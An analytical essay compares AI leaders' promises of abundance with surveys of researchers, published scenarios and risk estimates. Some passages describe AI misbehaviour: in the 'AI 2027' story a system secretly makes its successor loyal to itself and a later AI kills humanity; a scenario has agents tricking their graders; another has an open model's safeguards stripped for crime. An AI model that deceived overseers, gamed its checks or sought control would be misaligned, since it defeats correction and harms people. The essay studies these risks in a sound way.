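Altman (2024) published a shorter promise, *The Intelligence Age*, a month before Amodei's essay. He forecast that within a couple of decades people would do things that "would have seemed like magic to our grandparents". He also wrote that superintelligence was possible in "a few thousand days", a line that Morris (2024) highlighted in *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence could be just ‘a few thousand days’*. Three thousand days is a little over eight years, and The Decoder's *OpenAI chief Sam Altman predicts "Intelligence Age* notes that Altman allowed for a longer wait.

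Altman said this prosperity would depend on computing power becoming cheap and its benefits spreading widely. Like Amodei, he also described an unequal future. According to heise online's *OpenAI boss predicts "age of intelligence"*, he warned that if those conditions weren't met, countries might fight wars over AI and it might become a tool for the rich.

Altman wrote in *The Gentle Singularity* (2025) that "whole classes of jobs" would disappear, but that the world would grow richer so quickly that people could seriously consider new policy ideas. He also expected people's abilities to grow just as fast and wrote that "we'll all get better stuff", as quoted in TechRadar's *Sam Altman thinks superintelligence is within our grasp*.

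Greater wealth would make it easier to support people who lost their jobs, but it would not make governments do so, and being able to consider a policy is far short of having one. In *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, a reply to Altman, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thanks him for sharing his views but accuses him of reassuring readers that everything will be fine when, by default, it will not be.

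Musk uses the phrase "universal high income" for a future in which AI and robots give everyone a high standard of living, and he has forecast that money "won't matter in 2036". These claims are hard to reconcile, because a high income is useful only while money buys things. If both are literally true, the income would have to be temporary. The robots he described to Cruz could make manufactured goods very cheap, but they could not make more land in the centre of a popular city, so people would still need a way to decide who gets it.

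Hassabis says AI could bring an end to disease and scarcity, which he calls "radical abundance", but he thinks it could also lead to catastrophe. His comparison with "10 times the impact of the Industrial Revolution" is ambiguous despite the number, because "impact" could mean growth in output, improvement in living standards or upheaval.

### Amodei's essay on the risks

In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei set out what could prevent the future he had described in 2024. He sorted the dangers into five groups: AI systems that turn against people, individuals who use AI to cause mass destruction, governments or companies that use it to seize power, economic disruption, and the indirect effects of very rapid change. In *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, Kahn (2026) considered the proposed remedies more valuable than the warnings.

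He discusses economic disruption by assuming that AI poses no security threat and simply takes part in the economy. He therefore describes what could go wrong even if humanity avoids the catastrophes people usually mean by p(doom).

He expects AI to displace workers more severely than earlier machines did. Farm workers could move to factories because machines had replaced only some human abilities, but AI may match most mental abilities, including those that new jobs would require. It is also improving quickly, and its developers train away the weaknesses that would have left work for people. He fears less able workers could form an unemployed or very badly paid "underclass". He does not think slow adoption by companies, a move to physical work or a preference for human contact would protect most workers for long.

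Amodei's other economic worry is concentrated wealth. John D. Rockefeller's fortune was about 2% of American GDP at the time. Amodei says that share would be about $600 billion today, and that Musk's fortune is already roughly $700 billion. He imagines AI companies worth $30 trillion and personal fortunes of several trillion dollars. People that rich could control government policy, while ordinary citizens would lose the influence that comes from the economy needing their work.

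Amodei proposes better data on job losses, large-scale philanthropy and higher taxes on the rich or on AI companies, but describes these as ways to buy time. He also considers a future in which people live comfortably but become addicted to AI, or let it direct everything they do and lose any pride in their own achievements.

Amodei's claim about growth became stronger between the two essays. In 2024 he described growth of 20% a year in developing countries as a dream scenario that would not happen by default. In 2026 he recalled having suggested that sustained growth of 10–20% "may be possible", without limiting it to developing countries or repeating the caveat. He then used those rates as the background for his discussion of wealth in the United States.

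### The argument over "doomerism"

Amodei also asks readers to avoid "doomerism", by which he means the belief that catastrophe is inevitable and, more broadly, a quasi-religious way of thinking about AI's risks. He thinks sensational warnings in 2023 and 2024 provoked a backlash that made sensible policy harder. In a footnote, he applies the same criticism to prophecies of salvation.

Some pessimists argue that AI would inevitably try to take control of the world, because a system trained on many tasks would learn that power helps with nearly all of them. Amodei calls this a vague conceptual argument that people mistake for proof. He says real systems acquire a mixture of humanlike motives from the text they learn from, so they do not pursue one narrow goal. He still considers the danger real, because a highly capable system that is hard to control might become destructive for reasons nobody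 foresaw.

Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi, disputes much of this in *On The Adolescence of Technology*. He calls "doomerism" a slur and says that Amodei misrepresents his opponents. He argues that their case does not depend on a single-minded machine, because power is useful to a system whether it has one goal or a hundred. He blames the backlash mainly on a coordinated campaign by people with economic and political interests in AI. He also thinks Amodei presents himself as the sensible middle between two extremes when the evidence is much stronger on the worried side. In his view, a mild term such as "autonomy risks" hides the possibility that everyone dies.

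Mowshowitz endorses similar objections from Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher. Greenblatt objects to labels that dismiss people who think the risk is high, and says Amodei does not engage with their actual arguments. He also criticises Amodei for considering only modest advances beyond today's systems.

The criticism of the label is persuasive. A sensational tone may be a good reason to distrust a speaker, but it is not evidence about whether the risk is 5% or 50%. Showing that catastrophe is not inevitable also doesn't show that it is unlikely. Amodei says he disagrees that it is even probable "from first principles", but that leaves open how likely it is given experience with real systems.

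The disagreement about future advances also affects the middle outcomes. Mowshowitz expects a country of geniuses to improve itself rapidly, so he thinks asking how society would cope with it over several years is mostly the wrong question. If he is right, the mass unemployment Amodei describes might be a short stage before something far more extreme.

If humans did keep control, Mowshowitz thinks there would be enough wealth to give everyone material abundance through redistribution. But he says citizens would still lose the political leverage they have because the economy needs them, however the wealth was shared. People could then have all the goods they wanted but very little say in how they were governed. A speaker who measures success only by living standards would count this as abundance, even though it could be a serious and lasting harm.

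### Turning a promise into a testable claim

A promise of abundance is testable when it specifies how much will improve, for whom, by when, and through which institutions. "AI will cure cancer" specifies none of these fully. A testable version would state how far cancer deaths will fall, in which countries, by what year, and who will pay for the treatment. The table applies these four criteria to one promise from each leader.

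| Promise | How much? | For whom? | By when? | Through which institutions? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei: faster progress in biology | About ten times the usual pace | Perhaps half the health benefits reach the poorest countries | 5–10 years after powerful AI | Drug regulators, public health campaigns and charities |
| Altman: shared prosperity | Achievements that would once have seemed like magic | Everyone, if the benefits spread widely | A couple of decades from 2024 | Suppliers of cheap computing power |
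| Musk: money no longer matters | Goods for next to nothing | Everyone | 2036 | Not stated in the promise |
| Hassabis: an end to disease and scarcity | A complete end to both | Humanity in general | Not stated in the promise | Not stated in the promise |

Amodei's promise comes closest to being testable, although its deadline depends on when powerful AI arrives. Musk's has the clearest date, 2036, when anyone will be able to check whether people still need money for housing, food and medical care. If they do, his forecast will have been wrong, even if robots have made some goods cheaper.

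Altman expects some people to lose their jobs to AI, and his condition leaves open how they would get an income. Cheap computing power would let more people use AI, but that access would not itself provide an income. The institutions that would replace lost wages, such as a tax authority or a public fund, would therefore matter as much as the price of computing. The most useful addition to Hassabis's promise would be a list of the diseases and shortages he expects to end, because ending malaria is a very different forecast from ending all scarcity.

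### What the short statements leave out

Amodei has written about the futures between catastrophe and abundance, so his published work does not support the accusation that he hides them. He discussed unequal access to medicine, the possible defeat of democracy and the lack of an answer on jobs almost a year before he gave his 25% and 75%, and he returned to several of these problems in more detail four months afterwards. But the percentages are hard to reconcile with his 2024 essay, when he thought the triumph of liberal democracy was perhaps not even likely. If a future that goes "really, really well" must include that triumph, a 75% chance is too high unless he had become much more optimistic. If it need not, the 75% includes futures that fall well short of the one he had described.

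Even a long essay can leave readers with only the two extremes. Amodei writes thousands of words on jobs, wealth and dependence in his essay on AI's risks, but at the end he offers only two outcomes. Humanity either builds the "beautiful society" of his earlier essay or succumbs to "slavery and destruction". Readers who remember only the closing pages would come away with much the same picture as those who heard the two percentages.

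Some short statements do mention downsides. In *Sam Altman says Gen Z are the 'luckiest' kids in history* (Lichtenberg, 2025), Altman says that a new graduate should feel like "the luckiest kid in all of history", but also that some classes of jobs "will totally go away". In 2026 he predicted "a painful adjustment" over the next few years and intense debates about how to reshape society, according to Fortune (2026). But he presents the pain as temporary. He said he was not a "long-term jobs doomer", and he expects humanity to invent new roles.

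Altman has since said that the "jobs apocalypse" he once predicted probably won't happen, TIME reports in *Sam Altman Says AI 'Jobs Apocalypse' He Once Predicted Probably Won't Happen*. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network suggested to the magazine that Altman may be responding to Americans' negative opinion of AI, and said it was hard to know whether Altman's forecast had really changed. Altman's account of a difficult transition still leaves out the possibility that the difficulty lasts, which Amodei raises when he writes about a permanent shortage of useful work for people.

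## Futures that are neither catastrophe nor abundance, and how likely experts think them

A middle outcome can be mediocre, unequal or troubled. In a mediocre future, AI brings only small gains. In an unequal future, the gains are large, but a few people hold most of them. In a troubled future, many people benefit from AI but also live with serious, lasting harm short of catastrophe. These futures can overlap, since a country that suffers constant cyberattacks may also have a tiny, very rich elite.

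Scenario writers have described many such futures. *Five Worlds of AI*, by the computer scientists Aaronson and Barak, sketches five possible worlds without giving any of them a probability. *Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025), a study for the think tank Centre for Future Generations, arranges five scenarios by how fast AI progresses and how few organisations develop the best systems. The scenarios branch into different endings. *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026), an essay by Boaz Barak, who works at Harvard and OpenAI, discusses how the arrival of AGI could go badly. The last column of the table classifies a selection of these futures by the terms above.

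| Scenario | Source | What happens | Kind of outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-Fizzle | Aaronson and Barak | AI stays too costly or unreliable for most jobs | Mediocre |
| Futurama | Aaronson and Barak | A change as big as the industrial revolution, with less poverty | Good, but short of abundance |
| AI-Dystopia | Aaronson and Barak | Mass job losses, surveillance and a tiny rich elite | Unequal and troubled |
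| Singularia | Aaronson and Barak | Benevolent superintelligent machines meet every material need | Abundance |
| Paperclipalypse | Aaronson and Barak | Machines with other goals wipe out humanity | Catastrophe |
| A Bright Winter | Özcan and colleagues | Progress stalls, and cheap, useful AI spreads | Mediocre |
| Decentralised Mayhem | Özcan and colleagues | Criminals use freely available AI agents | Troubled |
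| The Agent Economy | Özcan and colleagues | Digital workers drive growth and leave labour behind | Unequal |
| Silicon Blackmail | Özcan and colleagues | A few firms become too powerful for governments to challenge | Unequal and troubled |
| "Hot mess" | Barak | Many moderate harms combine | Troubled, possibly ending in catastrophe |

The Futurama scenario fits none of the three labels. In it, AI gives more people access to food, healthcare and education, people keep using it as a tool, and most of the harm comes from human negligence or malice. Scarcity remains, so this is not abundance, but few people would call it mediocre. A speaker who says that AI will probably go "really, really well" could mean either Futurama or Singularia, which are very different futures.

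### Small gains

Aaronson and Barak's AI-Fizzle scenario could come about if each improvement in performance and reliability takes far more data and computing power than the last. People may then remain the cheaper and more dependable choice for most jobs, though AI would still take over some work and raise productivity. They compare AI with nuclear power, which once seemed to have limitless potential but had realised little of it decades later. Many would blame politics more than engineering for that, and Aaronson and Barak wonder whether AI could fizzle for political reasons too.

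Özcan and colleagues describe the technical side in more detail in their scenario The Plateau. AI companies use up the good text on the internet, so larger models bring smaller improvements. The companies then train AI agents by trial and error, with software "verifiers" that grade each attempt. This works well in narrow fields such as mathematics, but every new field needs its own verifier, and the agents often learn to trick the verifier without mastering the task. Businesses adopt the technology slowly because they have to customise it, check its security and train their staff, and investors lose patience.

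In the ending called A Bright Winter, the shares of AI companies crash, but small models run on ordinary phones and laptops, and tens of millions of people use AI for coding, research or companionship. The slow pace gives most people time to adapt. The scenario has progress flattening out by late 2026, but the leading systems kept improving through that year. A plateau could still come later, at a higher level of ability.

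The word "mediocre" is hard to apply to a gain that looks small in any one year but compounds over decades. Suppose AI raises a country's economic growth from 2% to 3% a year. After a decade the country is about 10% richer than it would otherwise have been, which voters might barely notice. After 50 years it is 63% richer, with an economy 4.4 times its original size instead of 2.7 times. A historian might rank that among the great economic changes, even though it would disappoint someone who expected robots to make nearly everything free.

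### Large gains for a few

If machines can do most jobs, income moves from people who work to people who own the machines. Suppose an economy produces 100 units of goods, of which workers receive 60 and owners 40. If AI doubles production to 200 but the workers' share falls to a quarter, they receive 50 units and are worse off than before.

Ownership could also become more concentrated. In Özcan and colleagues' Big AI scenario, training a leading model costs billions, and established American companies already control chips, cloud computing, data partnerships and the channels through which customers reach AI, so newcomers cannot compete. Fear of misuse leads to tight limits on models that anyone can download, which strengthens the same companies. The agents in this scenario still need human supervision, so a very unequal outcome does not require AI that can do everything.

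Barak discusses a more extreme version, the "permanent underclass", in which AGI makes human labour worthless and people who start without wealth have no way to acquire it. He notes that many economists doubt this is plausible. He also thinks it could not last in a democracy, because few politicians in either main American party hold to free markets on principle, and a government whose voters were mostly in economic pain would have to respond. The growth that put people out of work would also help pay for a larger safety net.

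Barak's argument depends on elections continuing to constrain the rich and powerful, and he says AI could weaken this constraint. Officials sometimes leak, blow the whistle or resign when a government orders them to go after its opponents, but AI systems doing the same jobs might obey. He adds that courts and legislatures have been slower than the executive to adapt to AI, and that a small group with the most advanced models could gain a strong political advantage. His argument also offers little to people in poorer countries. If a call-centre worker in Manila loses her job to a system whose owners live in California, she has no vote on how California or Washington taxes them.

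Suppose workers in the economy above keep 40% of the doubled output. They receive 80 units, a third more than before, while the owners' income triples to 120. Everyone is better off, but inequality has grown sharply. If production rose far enough, even a small share of it could give most people what Mowshowitz describes, material abundance without political influence. Barak would still not call it a good future if a small, unelected group were in charge, "even if we are materially well off".

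### AI that works and does lasting harm

In Decentralised Mayhem, a company releases a capable AI agent that anyone can download, with safeguards that resist attempts to retrain it for crime. Outside researchers break the safeguards within months, and uncensored copies spread online, where nobody can recall them. Professional hackers expand their operations, and lone amateurs gain tools they never had. The attacks are often shallow, but there are so many that small companies, shops and town governments cannot cope.

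In the scenario by Özcan and colleagues, governments ban the publication of the largest models and pay for better defences, and small businesses have to buy protection from AI companies. By 2029 people have got used to a digital life with less trust and constant vigilance. Nobody would call this doom, since society does not collapse and AI remains useful throughout.

Barak imagines a "hot mess" of accidents, rising inequality, disinformation and tension between countries, each too mild to be a catastrophe but destabilising in combination. He compares it to the First World War, in which no party intended a four-year global conflict. In one scenario, job losses turn the public against AI, which slows the building of data centres, and companies keep their scarce computing power for the richest customers. Terrorists then use AI in an attack. The American government panics and restricts new models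 to the laboratories and national security. China starts its own secret programme, and eventually one side believes it has a temporary advantage and is tempted to strike first.

Barak thinks AI will more likely than not turn out well. If it goes badly, he guesses that it will be through unemployment, distrust and unequal access to AI, and not through one rogue machine or one engineered virus. Troubled futures like this are hard to count because they could look like middle outcomes for several years and then end in war.

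Slow loss of human influence is the hardest case to classify. A ministry might let AI draft its rules, then decide routine applications, then set priorities, because at each step the system did the job better than the staff. Officials could reverse any one of these decisions, but after 30 years they might no longer understand the work well enough to take it back, and no one could identify the day people lost control. Whether this is a troubled future or a catastrophe depends mainly on whether it is permanent.

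### When a comfortable future counts as a catastrophe

Permanence is also central to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's account of existential catastrophe, which has four classes. The first is human extinction. In "permanent stagnation", humanity survives but never reaches technological maturity, the stage at which it can do nearly everything technology could ever allow. In a "flawed realisation", humanity reaches that stage, but in a way that is dismal and irreparable. In "subsequent ruination", humanity reaches it with good prospects and then destroys them.

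Bostrom compares a flawed realisation with what humanity could have achieved, not with how people live today. For example, a world government that no one can remove could give everybody food, medicine and entertainment but forbid any change in how people live, for ever. Its citizens might be healthier and more comfortable than almost anyone alive now. On Bostrom's account their world could still be an existential catastrophe, because humanity would have permanently lost most of its potential. How much it has to lose before the label applies is a matter of judgement.

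Someone who counts only extinction as doom would call the comfortable dictatorship a middle outcome, but under Bostrom's definition it is doom. This is one reason Christiano gave such different probabilities for different outcomes.

The classification also affects how many middle outcomes there can be. If every permanent and serious shortfall counts as a catastrophe, the only futures left in the middle are those that people can still improve and those that fall only a little short of the best. AI-Fizzle would usually be a future that people can still improve, since later generations could try again after a disappointing century for AI. It would be permanent stagnation only if nobody ever succeeded.

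### How AI researchers divide the 100%

Most of the evidence on how likely experts think these futures comes from AI Impacts, a research project that Katja Grace leads. In 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, it surveyed researchers who publish at the main AI conferences and journals. In one question, respondents assume that high-level machine intelligence, meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, will exist at some point. They then divide 100% probability among five kinds of long-run effect on humanity: extremely good, on balance good, neutral, on balance bad, and extremely bad (for example, human extinction).

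This question is better than "what is your p(doom)?" for learning about outcomes between catastrophe and abundance, because respondents have to say what they expect if catastrophe does not happen. The table gives the median (middle) answers. The 2016 figures come from *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017). The 2023 figures come from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), a survey of 2,778 researchers that reports medians for separate groups. Regions refer to where respondents took their first degree.

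| Respondents | Extremely good | On balance good | Neutral | On balance bad | Extremely bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All, 2016 | 20% | 25% | 20% | 10% | 5% |
| Industry, 2023 | 12.75% | 30% | 20% | 15% | 5% |
| Academia, 2023 | 10% | 25% | 20% | 15% | 5% |
| Asia, 2023 | 15% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 5% |
| North America, 2023 | 10% | 25% | 20% | 15% | 5% |
| Elsewhere, 2023 | 10% | 25% | 20% | 17.5% | 5% |

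The rows do not add up to 100%. The 2016 row comes to 80% and the row for academics to 75%, because the figures are medians, which need not total 100% even when every respondent's answers do. Suppose three people divide 100% between a good, a middling and a bad future. The first answers 90, 10 and 0, the second 0, 10 and 90, and the third 10, 80 and 10. The median for each future is 10%, so the medians total 30%. The means are about 33% each and total 100%.

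Adding the 10% and 5% in the academics' row therefore doesn't show that they give the extremes a combined 15% chance. But each median is informative by itself. The medians for "neutral" show that at least half the respondents in every group in the table gave that outcome a chance of 20% or more. Most of these researchers therefore do not share Musk's view that nothing lies between the extremes.

The mean for "extremely bad" in 2023 was 9%, higher than the median of 5% because a minority gave much larger figures. Of the respondents, 38% put the chance at 10% or more, and about one in ten put it at 25% or more. Because the means add up to 100%, the other four outcomes together averaged 91%, but that figure does not show how likely respondents thought abundance was.

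Grace and colleagues found that 64% of the researchers they surveyed gave some chance to both an extremely good outcome and an extremely bad one. About 68% thought good outcomes more likely than bad, yet nearly half of these optimists gave at least a 5% chance to something like extinction. Among the pessimists, 59% gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely good outcome.

The 64% figure includes a person who gave each extreme 1% and the middle 98%, as well as a person who gave each extreme 50% and the middle nothing, so it doesn't show that respondents expected one extreme or the other. The high medians for the three middle categories show that the second kind of answer was not typical. Between 2022 and 2023 the mean probability of extreme outcomes, good and bad, fell slightly, and the mean for "extremely bad" dropped from 14% to 9%. Over the same period, the date by which respondents expected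 an even chance of high-level machine intelligence moved 13 years earlier, from 2060 to 2047.

The five categories measure how good a future is overall, so they do not correspond neatly to mediocre, unequal and troubled futures. "On balance good" could cover small gains for everyone or huge gains with serious harm, and a respondent who shared Bostrom's views could have put a comfortable, unchangeable dictatorship under "extremely bad". Two respondents could also place the same future in different categories. Aaronson and Barak say of their own worlds that some people might see Futurama where others saw AI-Dystopia, just as people disagree about whether today's economy is a triumph over poverty or an unjust system.

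### Asking about catastrophe alone

Each participant in 2023 also received one of three questions about catastrophe alone. Because nearly the same people answered both kinds of question, the results show how much the wording affects a doom probability.

| Question in 2023 | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| "Extremely bad", as one of five outcomes of high-level machine intelligence | 9% | 5% |
| Future AI advances cause human extinction or similarly severe, permanent disempowerment | 16.2% | 5% |
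| The same, within the next 100 years | 14.4% | 5% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI causes the same | 19.4% | 10% |

The survey used extinction as an example of an "extremely bad" outcome, so that category should be at least as likely as extinction. Yet on average, respondents gave 9% to the broad category and 16.2% to extinction or disempowerment. The question about the broad category also told respondents to assume that high-level machine intelligence will exist, which should have raised their estimates. One plausible explanation for the gap is that this question made people divide 100% between five outcomes, so they had to think about the other four, while the extinction question mentioned only one. The median was 5% in both cases, so the difference comes mainly from respondents who gave high figures.

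Answers to the control question were also inconsistent. The group asked about extinction through loss of control of AI gave a higher average probability than the group asked the general question about extinction from AI, 19.4% against 16.2%. But loss of control is only one of the ways AI might cause extinction, alongside war or terrorism, so it cannot be more likely to do so than all of them together. The 2022 averages showed the same pattern, 20.5% against 15.7%. Naming a cause probably made extinction easier to imagine.

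A journalist who asks a chief executive for a p(doom) is asking the kind of question that drew the higher average. Nobody knows which wording produces more accurate forecasts, so the lower figure is not necessarily right.

### The survey of December 2024

AI Impacts ran the survey again in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), the median answer to the general question about extinction or disempowerment rose from 5% to 10%, and the mean to 18.3%. When AI Impacts combined all three versions of the question, 51% of researchers gave a chance of at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%.

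On the question about catastrophe alone, the mean rose by about two percentage points, from 16.2% in 2023 to 18.3%. The 9% from 2023 comes from a different question, which had five outcomes, so comparing it with the 18.3% would wrongly suggest that the risk had doubled. The respondents also expected high-level machine intelligence sooner, with an even chance by 2042. Their answers were 21 months old when AI Impacts published them, so they predate everything AI companies released in 2025 and 2026.

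Researchers disagreed on what to do about the risk. When asked which pace of development would make them most optimistic about the next five years, 34% chose faster, 34% slower and 29% the current pace. But 72% wanted more research on safety.

### Which harms worry experts most

Grace and colleagues also asked respondents in 2023 how much concern eleven scenarios deserved over the next thirty years. The scenarios that most often drew "substantial" or "extreme" concern were mostly harms that humanity would survive. They included false information, such as deepfakes (86%), manipulation of public opinion (79%), authoritarian rulers using AI to control their populations (73%), and worsening economic inequality (71%). Dangerous groups making powerful tools, such as engineered viruses, drew the same level of concern from 73% of respondents and could cause a catastrophe.

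The order was much the same in the later survey. Portfolio gives 83% for false information and 77% for manipulation, but 46% for a powerful AI with badly set goals. It also cites a separate study of more than 4,000 AI researchers, only 3% of whom named existential risk as their main concern when answering in their own words.

A respondent may worry about deepfakes because they are almost certain and about engineered viruses because they would be terrible. Grace and colleagues could not separate these two reasons, so their results on concern don't show how likely respondents thought each outcome was. A researcher can consistently give extinction a 10% chance and spend more time worrying about surveillance. Still, the answers suggest that when researchers think about AI going wrong, many of them think first of troubled and unequal futures.

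*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a late-2025 study that asked experts for probabilities. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer the same questions over several rounds and can revise their views in between. The 272 participants judged 18 of 24 risks more than 10% likely to have catastrophic results between 2025 and 2030 if business continued as usual. With practical measures to reduce the risks, five remained above 10%: inequality and unemployment; the centralisation of power; dangerous capabilities; weapons and cyberattacks; and environmental harm.

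"Catastrophic" has a much lower threshold here than in most talk of p(doom). It could mean more than a million deaths or a financial loss of more than $100 billion, about a third of 1% of what the American economy produces in a year. A wave of unemployment could easily cost that much without destroying the country. Most events that meet this threshold would belong to a troubled or unequal future. A headline about experts giving a 10% chance of "AI catastrophe" could therefore refer to something Amodei and Musk would not count as doom.

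In 2026, the website Cybernews asked 103 researchers to choose one answer describing AI's long-run effect. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 48.5% expected it to be very or fairly good, 19.4% somewhat negative and 9.7% extremely negative. These are shares of respondents, not probabilities. Someone who sees a 60% chance of a good result and a 30% chance of disaster has to choose one answer, and the results don't record the other. The sample is also too small for fine comparisons.

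### How much weight the surveys can bear

Of the people AI Impacts contacted, only 15% took part in 2023 and 10% in 2024. If worried researchers were more willing to answer, the results would exaggerate the concern in the field. Grace and colleagues tried to prevent this by describing the 2023 survey only vaguely in the invitation and offering $50 to those who completed it. They checked for response bias and found none large enough to change the results much. The 2024 sample probably contains too few people from the leading AI companies, because those companies have been publishing less at the conferences AI Impacts uses to find participants.

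The respondents might be poor forecasters even if the response rate were high. They know how AI systems work, but Grace and colleagues acknowledge that these experts may lack forecasting skill and knowledge of the non-technical factors that shape AI's effects. This limitation matters especially for the middle outcomes, because whether a large gain reaches most people depends on taxes, ownership and elections. An expert in training neural networks has no special insight into these.

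Small changes in wording also had large effects. In 2023 respondents gave machines an even chance of being able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. Others, who were asked about every occupation, gave 2116. An occupation is largely a collection of tasks, so the two dates should be close, but they are almost 70 years apart, and Grace and colleagues say they do not know why. They also cite an experiment in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by a factor of nearly a million depending on how the researchers asked. The estimates were much lower when participants first saw the odds of other rare events.

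How thinking about the subject affects researchers' estimates is also unclear, because the published figures conflict. In one set, 71% of the researchers who had thought a lot about smarter-than-human machines gave an extremely bad outcome a chance above 10%. In another, the same group's median was 5%. At least one of these figures is wrong, because if 71% had answered above 10%, the median would also be above 10%. On the separate extinction question, those who had thought more gave a median of 9%, against 5% for those who had thought less. Even if that difference is real, it could mean that thinking about the risk makes people more worried, or that worried people think about it more.

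Mowshowitz, in *AI Impacts Survey*, called the 2023 results "a very large survey full of contradictions". Grace writes in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that misunderstandings have led people to underestimate how robust the method is. The agreement between questions gives her some support, since in 2023 a majority gave at least a 5% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction on all four versions. The surveys are good evidence that most AI researchers neither dismiss a catastrophe nor expect one, and that they give substantial weight to outcomes between catastrophe and abundance, but poor evidence about whether the true chance of a catastrophe is 5% or 20%.

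### The forecasting panel

The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the tournament on extinction risk, also surveys a standing group of specialists, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), often about nearer and more measurable effects. Portfolio reports that the panel's experts expect generative AI to assist with 18% of American working hours by 2030, and that the median expert expects much less progress than the heads of the leading AI companies do. Reaching 18% would be a substantial change, but people would still do most of their work without AI.

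One of the panel's results became well known in a misleading form. The institute had described several scenarios for AI in 2030, and its report gave the chance of the "rapid" one as 23%. Critics, including the blogger titotal, objected that the experts had not estimated that probability. The institute then corrected its wording, according to a comment under *Introducing LEAP*. The experts had estimated what share of the panel would say, in 2030, that the real state of AI most closely resembled the rapid scenario, and their average answer was 23%.

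Two experts with very different views could both have given that answer. One might be certain that 23% of the panel will judge AI in 2030 to be closest to the rapid scenario and that the rest will disagree. The other might see a 23% chance that progress will be so fast that every panelist chooses the rapid scenario, and a 77% chance that none will. Only the second expert thinks unmistakably rapid progress by 2030 is possible.

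## The argument that little lies between the extremes

Most AI researchers give substantial weight to outcomes between catastrophe and abundance. Musk denies that there is anything in between. He has not set out his reasons, but there is a serious case for his view, with four premises:

1. Somebody will build superintelligence.
2. Whoever or whatever controls it will settle the long-run future.
3. If the controller uses it well, scarcity will end.
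4. The gains will then reach nearly everyone.

These premises lead to a bimodal forecast, with one peak of probability at very bad outcomes, another at very good ones, and little between. A superintelligence could outplan anybody who opposed it, so its goals, or its owner's, would prevail. If those goals excluded people, humanity would lose everything. If they were good, machines could do all the work, including building more machines, and sharing even a small part of the output would give people a great deal. In an economy a thousand times the size of today's, 1% of output would be ten times what the whole world produces now.

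A single p(doom) can seem to sum up a person's whole view of the future if there are only two possible outcomes, because the probability of one fixes the probability of the other. In *Why I do not have a strongly bimodal prediction of the distribution of future value*, Pešut describes a two-outcome story as the standard one on LessWrong, an online forum where people discuss AI risk. In this story, a very powerful AI arrives, and then either everyone dies or something close to utopia follows, depending on whether anyone has solved alignment. He presents it as a simplified idea in circulation, not as any particular thinker's position.

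### The two endings of "AI 2027"

The most detailed version of the argument is *AI 2027* (2025), a story by Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues about an American company, OpenBrain, that uses AI to speed up its own AI research. By September 2027, its best system is better at that research than any human and is secretly working to make its successor loyal to itself. Researchers find evidence of this, and a committee of executives and officials must decide whether to stop using the system while a Chinese rival is two months behind.

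In the "race" ending of *AI 2027*, the oversight committee continues development. The American and Chinese systems eventually agree on a joint successor that serves neither country, and in 2030 it kills humanity with biological weapons. In the "slowdown" ending, the committee votes 6–4 to stop and reassess. Researchers build systems whose reasoning they can read, and the superintelligence that follows obeys the committee. Many diseases become curable and poverty disappears.

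The good ending is hard to classify, even though the two endings look like doom and utopia. Kokotajlo and colleagues call it a "committee takeover" in the scenario's summary, but add that the committee uses its power in a way that is largely good for the world. A later interview announcement, *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, describes the same ending as an "irreversible concentration of power". That goes further than the story, in which the committee might hand control to Congress or keep it for ever. Kokotajlo and colleagues call both outcomes plausible.

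A scenario with two endings also does not show that only two are possible. Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and his co-authors first wrote the race ending, which seemed most plausible to them. They added the other to show a more hopeful course as well, and they explored many other branches that they did not publish. The scenarios by Özcan and colleagues have ten endings.

The table compares the premises that Musk, Amodei and the writers of "AI 2027" appear to accept.

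| Premise | Musk | Amodei | "AI 2027" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Somebody builds superintelligence | Yes; he sees no way to stop AI | Expects AI at the level of top human experts soon, but doubts that a far smarter system would achieve much more | Yes |
| Its controller settles the future | Does not say, though his two-way split seems to need it | Partly; he fears a seizure of power but stresses the limits of intelligence | Yes |
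| Good control ends scarcity | Yes | Largely, for disease and economic growth | Yes, except for goods such as Manhattan penthouses |
| Nearly everyone gains | Yes | Not by default | Yes for living standards, no for wealth and power |

Musk comes closest to accepting the whole argument. Amodei cannot base his 25% and 75% on it, because he doesn't think the gains will spread by themselves. In his February 2026 New York Times interview, he said that growth could become "really easy" while distribution became the hard part.

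### Will superintelligence arrive, and how quickly?

Narayanan and Kapoor, who also argued against basing policy on doom probabilities, challenge the first two premises in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They compare AI with electricity, so "normal" does not mean unimportant. They distinguish between inventing a method, turning it into useful products, and getting organisations to adopt them. Adoption is usually slowest, because people have to change their jobs, rules and habits. Factory owners, for instance, gained little from electric motors until they redesigned their factories, which took decades.

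They also distinguish intelligence from power. A very capable system can do much damage only if people give it access to money, weapons or infrastructure, or fail to protect them. Organisations can limit that access, monitor the system and keep people in charge of important decisions, even if they aren't sure its goals are good. On this account, AI changes the world over decades, which gives people many chances to correct mistakes, so a wide range of outcomes remains possible.

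Experience in 2026 supports part of this. Amodei told The New York Times that the technology would advance faster than the economy adopted it. He said AI coding had spread rapidly because programmers are used to new tools and follow AI closely, not because the models are inherently better at code. He expected banks and manufacturers to take longer because they were further from the AI world. Douthat added that hospitals still employed radiologists even though AI had been better at reading some scans for a while.

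But AI's abilities can improve very fast even while adoption is slow, and the leading systems kept improving through 2026. In the same interview, Amodei said his "country of geniuses" might be one or two years away, or perhaps five. If he is right, a few laboratories could have superhuman systems while most offices are still learning to use earlier ones.

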